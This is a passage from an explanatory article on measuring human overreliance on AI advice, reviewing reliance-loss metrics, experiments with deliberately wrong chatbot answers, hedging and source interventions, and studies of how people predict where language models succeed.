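### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong places

Guo and colleagues offer a way to measure reliance before the outcome of a decision is known. Their framework assumes a judge-advisor design, in which people give their own answer before seeing the AI's. A person's reliance level is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which they change to the AI's answer. They overrely on the AI if that share is higher than the one that would give the best expected payoff.

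To find out what the person's mistakes cost, Guo and colleagues compare the person's average payoff, $B$, with those of three imaginary decision-makers:

| Payoff | How the imaginary decision-maker chooses |
|---|---|
| Rational baseline, $R_\varnothing$ | Always follows the AI or always follows the person's own answer, whichever pays better overall |
| Rational benchmark, $R$ | Uses all the available information to make the best choice in each case |
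| Mis-reliant benchmark, $R^m$ | Uses the same information equally well, but has to follow the AI as often as the real person did |

The difference $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing$ is the most that choosing case by case can add. The framework then divides the person's shortfall into two parts:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}$$

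Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

One of the experiments they reanalysed, by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, used multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Some participants saw only its answers, and others also saw explanations of its top answer, its top two, or a mixture of both. In every group, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI would have alone. Explanations had no measurable overall effect on accuracy, because they helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The original researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much.

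Here is an example of how the reanalysis works, using invented figures that fit the results. Suppose a person and an AI each answer 65 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 42, only the person is right on 23, only the AI is right on another 23, and neither is right on 12. They give different wrong answers on 10 of those 12, so they disagree on 56 questions in all.

The person follows the AI on 36 of these disagreements. The AI is right in 17 of them, the person was right in 15, and neither was right in four. The person ends up with 67 right answers, two more than either would get alone.

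| Payoff | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Rational baseline, $R_\varnothing$ | 65 |
| Actual performance, $B$ | 67 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark, $R^m$ | 85 |
| Rational benchmark, $R$ | 88 |

Someone who made perfect choices would get 88 answers right and would follow the AI between 23 and 33 times, depending on what they did with the ten questions where the choice makes no difference. Anyone who follows it 36 times must make at least three wrong choices, so $R^m$ is 85. The reliance loss is 3/23, or 0.13, and the discrimination loss is 18/23, or 0.78. This person relies on the AI too often, but rejecting three more of its answers at random would gain nothing.

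Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in the LSAT data. People followed the AI too often, but this accounted for very little of their loss. Nearly all of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore have done little good, but information about where it tends to fail might have helped.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the imaginary decision-maker knows. Every LSAT question is different, so the data can't show how often the AI is right on questions exactly like a given one. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated the observed results as known, which in effect gives the decision-maker the answer key. Without the key, even a very careful person might choose correctly on only 70% of the 46 questions in the example where exactly one party was right. That person would get about 74 answers right,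 which would put the real participant seven short of the benchmark instead of 21. When Guo and colleagues grouped similar cases to reduce this problem, discrimination was still the main source of loss.

The calculation is less informative when one party is much better than the other. In Lai and Tan's experiment, also reanalysed, an AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even ideal use of people's judgements barely improved on the AI alone. Guo and colleagues concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. Even a modest shortfall also produces a large loss score, because the shortfall is divided by such a small $\Delta$.

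The same method gives a different diagnosis for the lawyer's checks. On 300 requests she skipped 270 checks and lost 1,452 dollars. If she had skipped the best 270, which were all the checks on letters and contract summaries plus 70 on lists, she would still have lost 1,180 dollars. Skipping too many checks therefore accounts for 1,180 dollars of her loss, and skipping the wrong ones for only 272. Unlike the LSAT participants, she would gain a lot from a general reminder to check more.

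Some changes to a product alter how much people rely on it without making them better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), breaking an AI's advice down by type of input raised the rate at which participants followed right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the rate at which they corrected wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. If those rates held for an AI of any accuracy, the change would produce more right answers whenever the AI was right more than about 55% of the time.

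### When the estimate can't settle the question

Suppose the lawyer also uses the model for emails to clients, and it gets 97 of 100 test emails right. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 92% to 99%, so the true reliability could be above or below her 95% bar. At 92%, she loses $1.20 per email by skipping the check, and at 99% she gains $1.60. The evaluator therefore has no good grounds for calling her overreliant if she skips the checks or underreliant if she makes them.

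The lawyer still has to choose between checking and skipping the check. Her expected payoff is linear in the model's reliability, so she needs only an average estimate of it. If she starts by treating all reliabilities as equally likely, 97 successes in 100 give an average of 96.1%, and skipping the check gains about 40 cents per email. Skipping is therefore the better bet, but the evidence is too weak to fault someone who prefers to check.

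This uncertainty affects even tasks that look safe. If the 98% figure for letters came from 100 trials, its interval would be 93% to 99%, which also includes the bar. A result of 485 out of 500 would be just enough to place a task above the bar, with an interval of 95.1% to 98.2%. The lists don't need a larger test, because 60 right answers out of 100 give an interval of 50% to 69%, which is entirely below the bar.

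The bar is uncertain too. If an accepted error could cost from $25 to $100, the bar is between 90% and 97.5%. An evaluator can draw that range as a band on the acceptance curve and judge users only on tasks whose reliability interval lies entirely above or below the band.

### Whether better models will end overreliance

Ibrahim and colleagues discuss the objection that overreliance is temporary, since people can hardly rely too much on a model that is almost never wrong. The payoffs partly support this view. If the model's reliability on lists rose from 60% to 98% and the lawyer still accepted 90% of them unchecked, her habit would cost her $0.12 per list instead of $12.60.

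Improving a model's reliability is worth most on tasks where the user accepts its answer without checking. For the lawyer, each extra percentage point is worth 70 cents per request on those tasks, 30 cents on tasks she checks, and nothing on tasks she does herself. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to maximise the user's expected payoff instead of accuracy. With a simple classifier that predicted deaths in hospital, this raised the expected payoff from 0.694 to 0.760, although accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. But the expected payoff was calculated from the classifier's own probabilities. When Bansal and colleagues scored the decisions against actual outcomes, they found that the new training had lowered the payoff from 0.800 to 0.765.

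Ibrahim and colleagues reply that errors are harder to detect in more capable systems because these systems' outputs are more convincing. They add that people will still have to oversee these systems for legal and social reasons.

Errors can also go unnoticed because people check less often, which may be a sensible response to a better model. Suppose an update raises the model's reliability on a task from 94% to 96%. The lawyer rightly stops checking, and her average payoff rises from 16.20 to 17.20 dollars. But she now accepts four wrong answers in every 100 requests, more than three times the 1.2 she accepted before the update.

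In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them AI recommendations whose quality he varied at random. The abstract reports that recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to select the AI's candidate automatically. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. The loss of accuracy is a warning, but whether the recruiters were wrong to save the time depends on how much harm a bad assessment does.

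People may also become worse at noticing errors when they do check. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on vigilance, which has found that people watching for a signal miss it more often as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. In a dissertation on automated systems, Bailey found that operators trusted a system more when it was more reliable, and monitored it less well as their trust grew.

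*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993) provides less direct evidence. In this well-known pair of experiments, forty people operated a flight simulator while an automatic system monitored it for malfunctions. They were much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. The experiments tested the effect of steady reliability more than that of rare errors, and the participants also had to steer and manage fuel. A lawyer reading a single letter has fewer distractions, but she may have many other letters to read.

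If people do notice fewer errors as models improve, the consequences depend on the stakes. For the lawyer's letters, a lower catch rate makes skipping the check easier to justify, because the check prevents less harm. But on a job where the model is 98% reliable and an accepted error costs 2,000 dollars, she gains 9.60 dollars per request by using the model with checks if she catches 80% of errors. If she catches only 20%, she loses 14.40 dollars per request with checks and 20.40 without them, so she should not use the model for that job.

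## Experiments in which the model's errors are known

To measure how readily people accept a model's mistakes, an experimenter needs to know which answers are wrong. The experimenter can collect a model's real answers, grade them, and show participants a mixture of right and wrong ones. The experimenter can also plant errors, for example by secretly instructing a chatbot to give a particular wrong answer. The next step is to compare how often participants accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones. If the two rates are equal, participants are not telling right answers from wrong ones.

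### Following a chatbot on trick questions

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In a famous question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people conclude that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

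In the first experiment, 121 of the 359 participants worked alone. The other 238 could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on each question. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer on about half the questions and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short explanation either way. Participants who consulted it followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

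These figures leave out almost half the questions, because participants often didn't open the chat. For every 100 questions of each kind, they behaved like this:

| | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted it and followed its advice | 50 | 42 |
| Consulted it and rejected its advice | 4 | 11 |
| Did not consult it | 46 | 47 |

Participants thus took the wrong advice on about 42% of the questions where the chatbot would have given it. The 79.8% figure describes only those who chose to ask. Participants who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often, and those who enjoyed effortful thinking consulted it less. Someone who already knew an answer also had little reason to ask. If the wrong answers had appeared automatically beside every question, participants might well have accepted less than 79.8% of them.

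The selection biases the comparison between right and wrong advice less. Participants decided whether to consult the chatbot before they saw its answer, and they consulted it about equally often whether that answer was right or wrong. The 13-point gap is therefore fair evidence that those who consulted it were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad.

Many of the wrong answers participants accepted were on questions they would have got wrong anyway. People working alone answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those with access to the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, so the wrong advice led to about 14 fewer right answers per 100 questions. If access made no difference when people didn't consult the chatbot, that is about 27 fewer right answers per 100 consultations. Participants accepted about 80 wrong answers per 100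 consultations, so roughly 53 of those probably replaced an answer that would also have been wrong.

Access to the chatbot helped overall, even though half its advice was wrong. Participants with access averaged 51% accuracy, five percentage points higher than people working alone. If their accuracy after right advice and after wrong advice stayed the same at other error rates, access would lower overall accuracy only when the chatbot was right less than about 36% of the time.

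Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", which is adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The researchers acknowledge that deferring to a better-performing system can be the best choice. However, accepting an answer doesn't by itself show how much the person scrutinized it. The confidence ratings are more troubling, because participants with access to the AI averaged 77%, compared with 65% for those without, and their confidence did not fall significantly when they had faced more wrong advice.

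In a second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per question. Without the limit, those who consulted the chatbot followed 80.3% of its right advice and 74.6% of its wrong advice. With the limit, the figures were 67.4% and 72.3%, but the difference between the two patterns could have been due to chance.

The third experiment, with 450 people, had more success in reducing acceptance of wrong advice. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right. When the advice they requested was wrong, they accepted it 57.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% in the control group. When it was right, they accepted it slightly more often than the control group did (92.2% compared with 87.6%). They had therefore become better at telling right advice from wrong, and not just more suspicious of advice in general.

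It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the money and how much from the feedback. Participants learned from the feedback when the chatbot had misled them, which ordinary users may never find out. The money and feedback together also raised accuracy on a question answered without AI from 42.4% to 64.2%, so people may have caught more of the chatbot's errors because they tried harder to solve the puzzles.

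### Giving up "I don't know"

Someone who doubts an answer can also decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied that choice in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

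These questions were chosen because the model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. The newer models tested, including GPT-5.5, often got most of the questions right, but all failed on one of them. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to wrong answers, not how often current models give them.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions people declined to answer, without and then with access to AI advice.

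| Experiment | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live chatbot on request | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b: prepared AI answers on request | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3: as 1b, with reminders of any stakes | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| 4: as 3, but AI answers shown automatically | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

The effect is large in every comparison, and it persists in the last experiment, where participants did not choose whether to see the advice. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on the kind of selection present in Shaw and Nave's acceptance rates.

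Participants with AI advice gave more answers but got fewer right. When no money was at stake, their accuracy across all six questions was 9.2%, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. The advice must therefore have led to wrong answers from some people who would otherwise have been right, as well as from some who would have said they didn't know. Average confidence, which only the second experiment measured, was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

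Participants were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. In the third experiment, those with stakes asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy with AI available rose from 11% to 16%. They would still have earned more by declining every question. In the fourth experiment, participants who had AI and stood to win or lose money were right 14% of the time and declined 7% of the time, which works out to a loss of about 39 cents over six questions, compared with about 4 cents for those without AI.

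Under this payment rule, answering earns money on average if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In the second experiment, people with AI and money at stake had an average confidence of 73.5, so by their own estimate answering would usually earn them money, but they were right only 17% of the time. Their main error was overestimating how likely the answers were to be right, which a small penalty for mistakes does little to correct.

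Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. That conclusion is too strong, because although the researchers knew they had picked questions the model would fail, a participant might reasonably have expected a chatbot to know about films. Judged by the outcome, participants clearly overrelied on it. Whether relying on it was unreasonable depends on how often such a chatbot is right about films in general, which these experiments weren't designed to measure. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the advice is usually correct.

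### Disclaimers, hedges and sources

Researchers also use known errors to test whether a change to the interface helps people reject bad advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three such changes with 400 participants, who answered two difficult questions from the LSAT law-school test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered before and after seeing advice generated with GPT-4o, which was good as often as it was bad.

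One group saw a disclaimer asking them to verify the information. Another saw highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. A third saw advice that implied an answer without stating it. On the LSAT questions where the advice differed from participants' first answers, they switched to it this often:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% |
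| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implied answers reduced acceptance of wrong advice. They also seem to have reduced acceptance of right advice, but that reduction was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of the first column to the second (p = 0.04), which is weak evidence in an experiment with several comparisons. None of the changes significantly improved the ratio for the bean estimates. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

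The equal mix of good and bad advice can make an intervention look more useful than it would be in practice, because an intervention that helps with a poor model can do harm with a good one. Suppose the LSAT percentages hold on 100 questions where a user and the model disagree. If the model is right on 50 of them, highlighting makes the user reject nine more wrong answers and seven more right ones. If the model is right on 90, highlighting makes the user reject about two more wrong answers and 13 more right ones.

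Users also agree with a model less often when it hedges, meaning that it expresses doubt in words. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources. Most participants also saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, half of which were wrong. For some participants, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

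| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

People who never saw the AI's answers still matched them 58.4% of the time, so much of the 80.9% agreement would have happened anyway. They were also the most accurate group, probably because about 93% of them reported searching the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged AI answers.

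First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but the smaller changes with general hedges could have been due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, accuracy appeared to improve because people accepted fewer wrong answers. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers might raise accuracy more.

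Hedging some answers may also make the others look safer. In the group with general hedges, people agreed with 70.9% of hedged answers and 84.7% of unhedged ones. In the group that saw no hedges, they agreed with 80.9%. The difference between 84.7% and 80.9% is small and may be due to chance, but a product that hedges only some of its errors could make the remaining ones more convincing.

Explanations and sources have different effects. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, varying whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources.

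Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources also increased acceptance of right answers, though by less, and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. The effect of sources is better because it improves results whether the model is usually right or usually wrong. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and those three may have differed from the others in other ways.

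### Wrong advice to professionals

Most participants in these experiments had no special knowledge of the questions. Professionals may know enough to reject bad advice, and a study of radiologists suggests that experience helps, though not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the study, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

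| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The falls reflect both the harm from bad advice and any help from good advice, which is included in the first column. According to the review, the figures should not be applied directly to practice because the AI was simulated. Its suggestions were also ratings rather than the fluent arguments a language model can offer.

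A larger simulated study, of 223 healthcare professionals, had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. The review states that correct advice made accurate decisions ten times as probable, but this presumably refers to odds, since probability can rise tenfold only from a baseline of 10% or less.

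*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists. The less-experienced physicians gained much less when the model's responses were biased. The people who benefit most from a model's help may therefore also lose the most when it is wrong.

### From acceptance rates to accepted errors

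All these experiments measure how often people accept an answer given that it is wrong. A company or regulator will usually also want to know how many wrong answers people accept in ordinary use, and that depends on how many the model gives. If a model is right with probability $p$ and people accept a share $a_w$ of its wrong answers, then

$$\text{accepted errors per 100 answers} = 100\,(1-p)\,a_w$$

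If people accept 80% of wrong answers, they accept 16 errors per 100 answers from a model that is 80% accurate, but only 1.6 from a model that is 98% accurate. The next table also assumes that people accept 93% of right answers, as participants did when they consulted the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment.

| Model's accuracy | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 | Right answers accepted, per 100 | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
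|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 46.5 | 46% |
| 80% | 16 | 74.4 | 18% |
| 98% | 1.6 | 91.1 | 1.7% |

The last column shows that people's judgement contributes little at these acceptance rates. If people accepted every answer, the shares would be 50%, 20% and 2%. Almost all of the improvement from one row to the next comes from the model.

The same calculation works for each kind of task. If the lawyer accepts 80% of wrong answers on both letters and lists of decisions, she passes on 1.6 bad letters and 32 bad lists per 100 requests of each kind. An experiment that showed her only wrong answers would find the same overreliance rate for both tasks, even though she would accept 20 times as many bad lists as bad letters in her work.

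The acceptance rate still matters. A hospital that counts on its doctors to catch an AI's mistakes needs to know that they will miss four out of five, however rare those mistakes are. The rate also allows a fair comparison of two interfaces, provided the evaluator also looks at how often users accept right answers.

### When the error rate changes behaviour

The calculation assumes that people would accept the same share of wrong answers at any error rate, and they may not. The advice was wrong about half the time in the experiments by Shaw and Nave, Bo and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues, and almost every time in those by Marcoccia and colleagues. Few people who noticed a product failing that often would keep using it.

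People who notice frequent errors will probably become more suspicious, so an experiment full of errors could understate how often they would accept a rare one. Older research on automation also suggests that people monitor a consistently reliable system less closely. Being in an experiment could itself make people more suspicious. Bo and colleagues point out that their participants may have guessed that the researchers were studying their reliance on the model, and become more cautious.

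The frequency of errors may matter little if participants don't notice them. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants were about as confident after a lot of wrong advice as after a little. The only participants told when they had gone wrong were those who received feedback in the third experiment, and they rejected far more of the wrong advice. The effect of an artificial error rate therefore probably depends on whether participants can recognize the errors.

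If a model is very accurate, misestimating the share of its errors that people accept can't change the number of accepted errors by much. With 98% accuracy, people who accept 80% of the errors accept 1.6 wrong answers per 100 answers, and people who accept every error accept two. But the misestimate could change the conclusion about how well human review works, because a reviewer who accepts 80% of errors catches one in five, while one who accepts 95% catches one in 20.

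One practical reason researchers use so many errors is that they then need fewer answers in total. To observe 100 decisions about wrong answers, they need 200 answers from a model that is right half the time, but 5,000 from one that is right 98% of the time. If people accept 80 of the 100 wrong answers, the 95% Wilson interval for the acceptance rate is 71% to 87% in both cases.

An evaluator could show 100 people 50 answers each, a manageable total of 5,000, with one error placed at random in each set. Other groups would see five or 25 errors per set. If people accepted wrong answers at the same rate in every group, that would support using error-heavy experiments to predict behaviour with better models. If the rate rose as errors became rarer, the evaluator would know roughly how much those experiments understate the problem.

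The errors also need to resemble the model's own. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments gave wrong answers chosen to be tempting, and a real model's mistakes might be easier or harder to spot. An evaluator can reduce this problem by using errors the model has made on users' requests, in proportion to how often each type occurs.

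## Whether users know where a model is reliable

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the questions and participants decided what to do with the answers. At work, people also choose what to ask. If the lawyer writes her own letters and delegates only her lists of court decisions to the model, she has delegated the wrong task before she reads any of its output.

Whether a user relies on a model for a task depends partly on whether she expects it to succeed. An evaluator can ask users about these expectations and compare them with the model's reliability on each kind of task.

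### Performance on the tasks people choose

A benchmark gives every question a fixed weight, but users send a model the questions they think it can answer. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, express the difference with two sums. Let $t(x)$ be 1 if the model answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{benchmark performance} = \sum_x p(x)\,t(x), \qquad \text{performance in use} = \sum_x h(x)\,t(x)$$

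where $p(x)$ is the benchmark's weight for the question and $h(x)$ is the share of a user's requests that it makes up. Unlike $p$, $h$ can change with the model, because people form different expectations of different models.

A better model can therefore perform worse in use. In an example from the paper, one model answers every arithmetic question correctly and fails at everything else. A stronger model does arithmetic equally well and can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the weaker model may see that it can only do arithmetic and use it only for that, so all its answers are right. A user who tries the stronger one may conclude that it is good at all mathematics. If she sends it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, a third of its answers are wrong.

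Whether she is worse off depends on how much an error costs. Suppose, as with the lawyer, that a right answer gains her 20 dollars and a wrong one loses her 50. She then earns 2,000 dollars with the weaker model on 100 questions. With the stronger model, she earns 4,000 dollars on 200 right answers but loses 5,000 on the other 100, a net loss of 1,000. If an error cost less than 20 dollars, the stronger model would be the better choice despite its lower accuracy in use.

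Vafa and colleagues also prove that a reversal is possible whenever one model correctly answers every question that another does, as long as the better model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker model gets at least one right. Their proof uses a hypothetical user who sends the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right. Real users don't choose tasks this way, so the proof doesn't show how often reversals happen, which depends on how people form their expectations.

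### What people infer from one answer

Nobody can test a model on every question, so people generalize from the answers they have seen. Vafa and colleagues describe this with a human generalization function, which gives a person's belief that a model will answer question $x$ correctly after seeing its answer to a different question, $x'$.

To measure it, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered another question, and asked for the estimate again. They didn't name the model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, covering subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles, and the survey produced 18,972 examples.

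Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged. For instance, a right answer about a television sitcom should barely change anyone's confidence in a model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used its predictions to choose most of the pairs for the next stage. The data are good for studying how beliefs change, but they overstate how often beliefs change.

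People's inferences were fairly predictable. On new pairs of questions, BERT predicted whether beliefs would change with an AUC of 0.81. A predictor that used only whether the model's first answer was right had an AUC of 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised the AUC to 0.69. So people were using more of the content than just its subject label.

They also reacted more to failures than to successes. According to BERT's predictions for 10,000 random pairs, a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's belief about the other question, compared with 32% for a right one. Seeing a model fail a basic question about colours may well reduce people's confidence in its chemistry, while a correct answer does little to raise it. One respondent explained a change of mind by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question."

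These inferences can fail even when two questions look nearly the same. After seeing a model correctly track which positions some football players had swapped, people became more confident that it could answer another question about the same players. Llama-2 70B, one of the models tested, got the first question right and the second wrong.

### Are larger models harder to predict?

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the actual results of eight models. Their score gives credit for high belief on questions the model gets right and for low belief on questions it gets wrong. If $b$ is the belief that the model will succeed, the score is

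$$\frac{\sum_{\text{right}} b \;+\; \alpha \sum_{\text{wrong}} (1-b)}{n_{\text{right}} + \alpha\, n_{\text{wrong}}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ reflects how much worse it is to use a wrong answer than to miss a right one. A person with that weight should use the model only when its chance of success is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 50% for $\alpha = 1$ and 99% for $\alpha = 99$.

Here are the scores for half of the models:

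| | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%. Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best score at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, which leads people to use them too widely when mistakes have serious consequences.

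The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Alpaca leads GPT-4 by only 0.013 at the 99% threshold, while GPT-4 leads by 0.103 at 50%. Each score comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the paper reports no uncertainty intervals. If GPT-4 got 100 of those questions wrong, and beliefs about them had a standard deviation of 0.15, chance alone could easily shift its score by 0.015.

The beliefs in this comparison were also simulated. Vafa and colleagues used BERT to predict when a belief would change, then moved it towards the average that survey respondents had reported after a right or wrong answer. The simulation depends on the questions and on whether the first answer was right, so a model that gives more right answers raises expectations of its other answers, including the wrong ones. This is a plausible account of how false confidence arises, but no one in the study formed an impression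 of GPT-4 and then decided what to ask it.

The score is easy to misread. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and people's average belief in its success is 0.7 on those questions and 0.6 on the 20 it gets wrong. At a 50% threshold, the score is 0.64. At 99%, each wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, and the score drops to 0.41, close to the average disbelief of 0.4 on the questions the model got wrong. By that reading, the simulated users gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca, on average, a little over a 60% chance of success on questions the model got wrong. Someone who required 99% certainty would rarely give a model a question with that chance of success.

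The score also does not account for how often a model fails. Suppose GPT-4 fails on 20 of 100 questions and Alpaca on 60. A user who gives each model about 60% of the questions it will fail would get 12 errors from GPT-4 and 36 from Alpaca. A second measure in the paper's appendix, based on cross-entropy, also weakens the case for a general reversal, because GPT-4 has the best result at a 95% threshold and becomes the worst only at 99%.

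### Judging a model as if it were a person

It is often reasonable to assume that a person who can do a hard task can also do an easier one. That assumption may be much less reliable for a model.

Vafa and colleagues compared people's predictions about humans and models, using high-school chemistry questions and simple logic puzzles. People again saw one answer and predicted another, but this time the answers could come from a human or a model, and they weren't told which. When they were more confident that a human would be right, the human was right more often, but the relationship was less clear for models. The comparison covers only two tasks, and only 15 people supplied the human answers, so it is suggestive at best.

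Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, hypothesize that people treat an AI's failures on tasks humans find easy, and its successes on tasks humans find hard, as strong evidence about its overall performance. Their laboratory experiments show that projecting human difficulty onto AI predictably distorts people's beliefs. It can also lead to poor decisions about when to use the AI, because an AI that fails a task that is easy for humans may still perform well overall.

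Projection can cause errors in both directions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user thinks a model is equally likely to be good or bad. She assumes that models, like people, do worse on tasks people find hard, so she expects a good model to get 95% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones right, and a bad model to get 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones right. In fact, a good model succeeds 80% of the time and a bad one 40%, however hard people find the task.

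| What the user sees | Her belief that the model is good | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on one easy task | 11% | 25% |
| Success on one hard task | 88% | 67% |

A user who judges a model by the first answer she sees will give up on it too quickly if that answer is a silly mistake, or trust it too much if the answer is impressive. This could affect what she asks the model to do for months afterward.

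The numbers are exaggerated in one respect, because how hard people find a question does predict model errors to some extent. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) found this relationship, but also found that making models larger and training them to follow instructions had not produced a range of easy questions on which users could depend on them.

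Both findings can be true. If a model gets 95% of easy questions right, 70% of moderate ones and 30% of hard ones, how hard people find a question is a good guide to which questions the model is more likely to get right. But a user who needs 99% reliability still has to check answers at every level of difficulty, and she will probably check the easy ones least.

Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, argued in a press release, AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, that having users supervise models is not the solution, because users rely on models too much and can't recognize errors at different levels of difficulty. That goes too far as a general rule, since the participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment rejected many more wrong answers when they had money at stake and immediate feedback. But it is a fair warning to anyone who plans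 to let users judge a model's limits by what seems hard to them.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also collected dozens of examples of similar problems in models released too late to be included in the paper, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call the examples anecdotal. The examples show that the failures still happened, but not how often.

### What people learn from reading the answer

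Users can revise their expectations of a model after reading its answer, but experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, with 301 participants, show that the text of the answer may do little to help them. The researchers measured two gaps between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's internal confidence. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each matches the model's accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones.

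The discrimination gap was similar for three models. The figures are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance:

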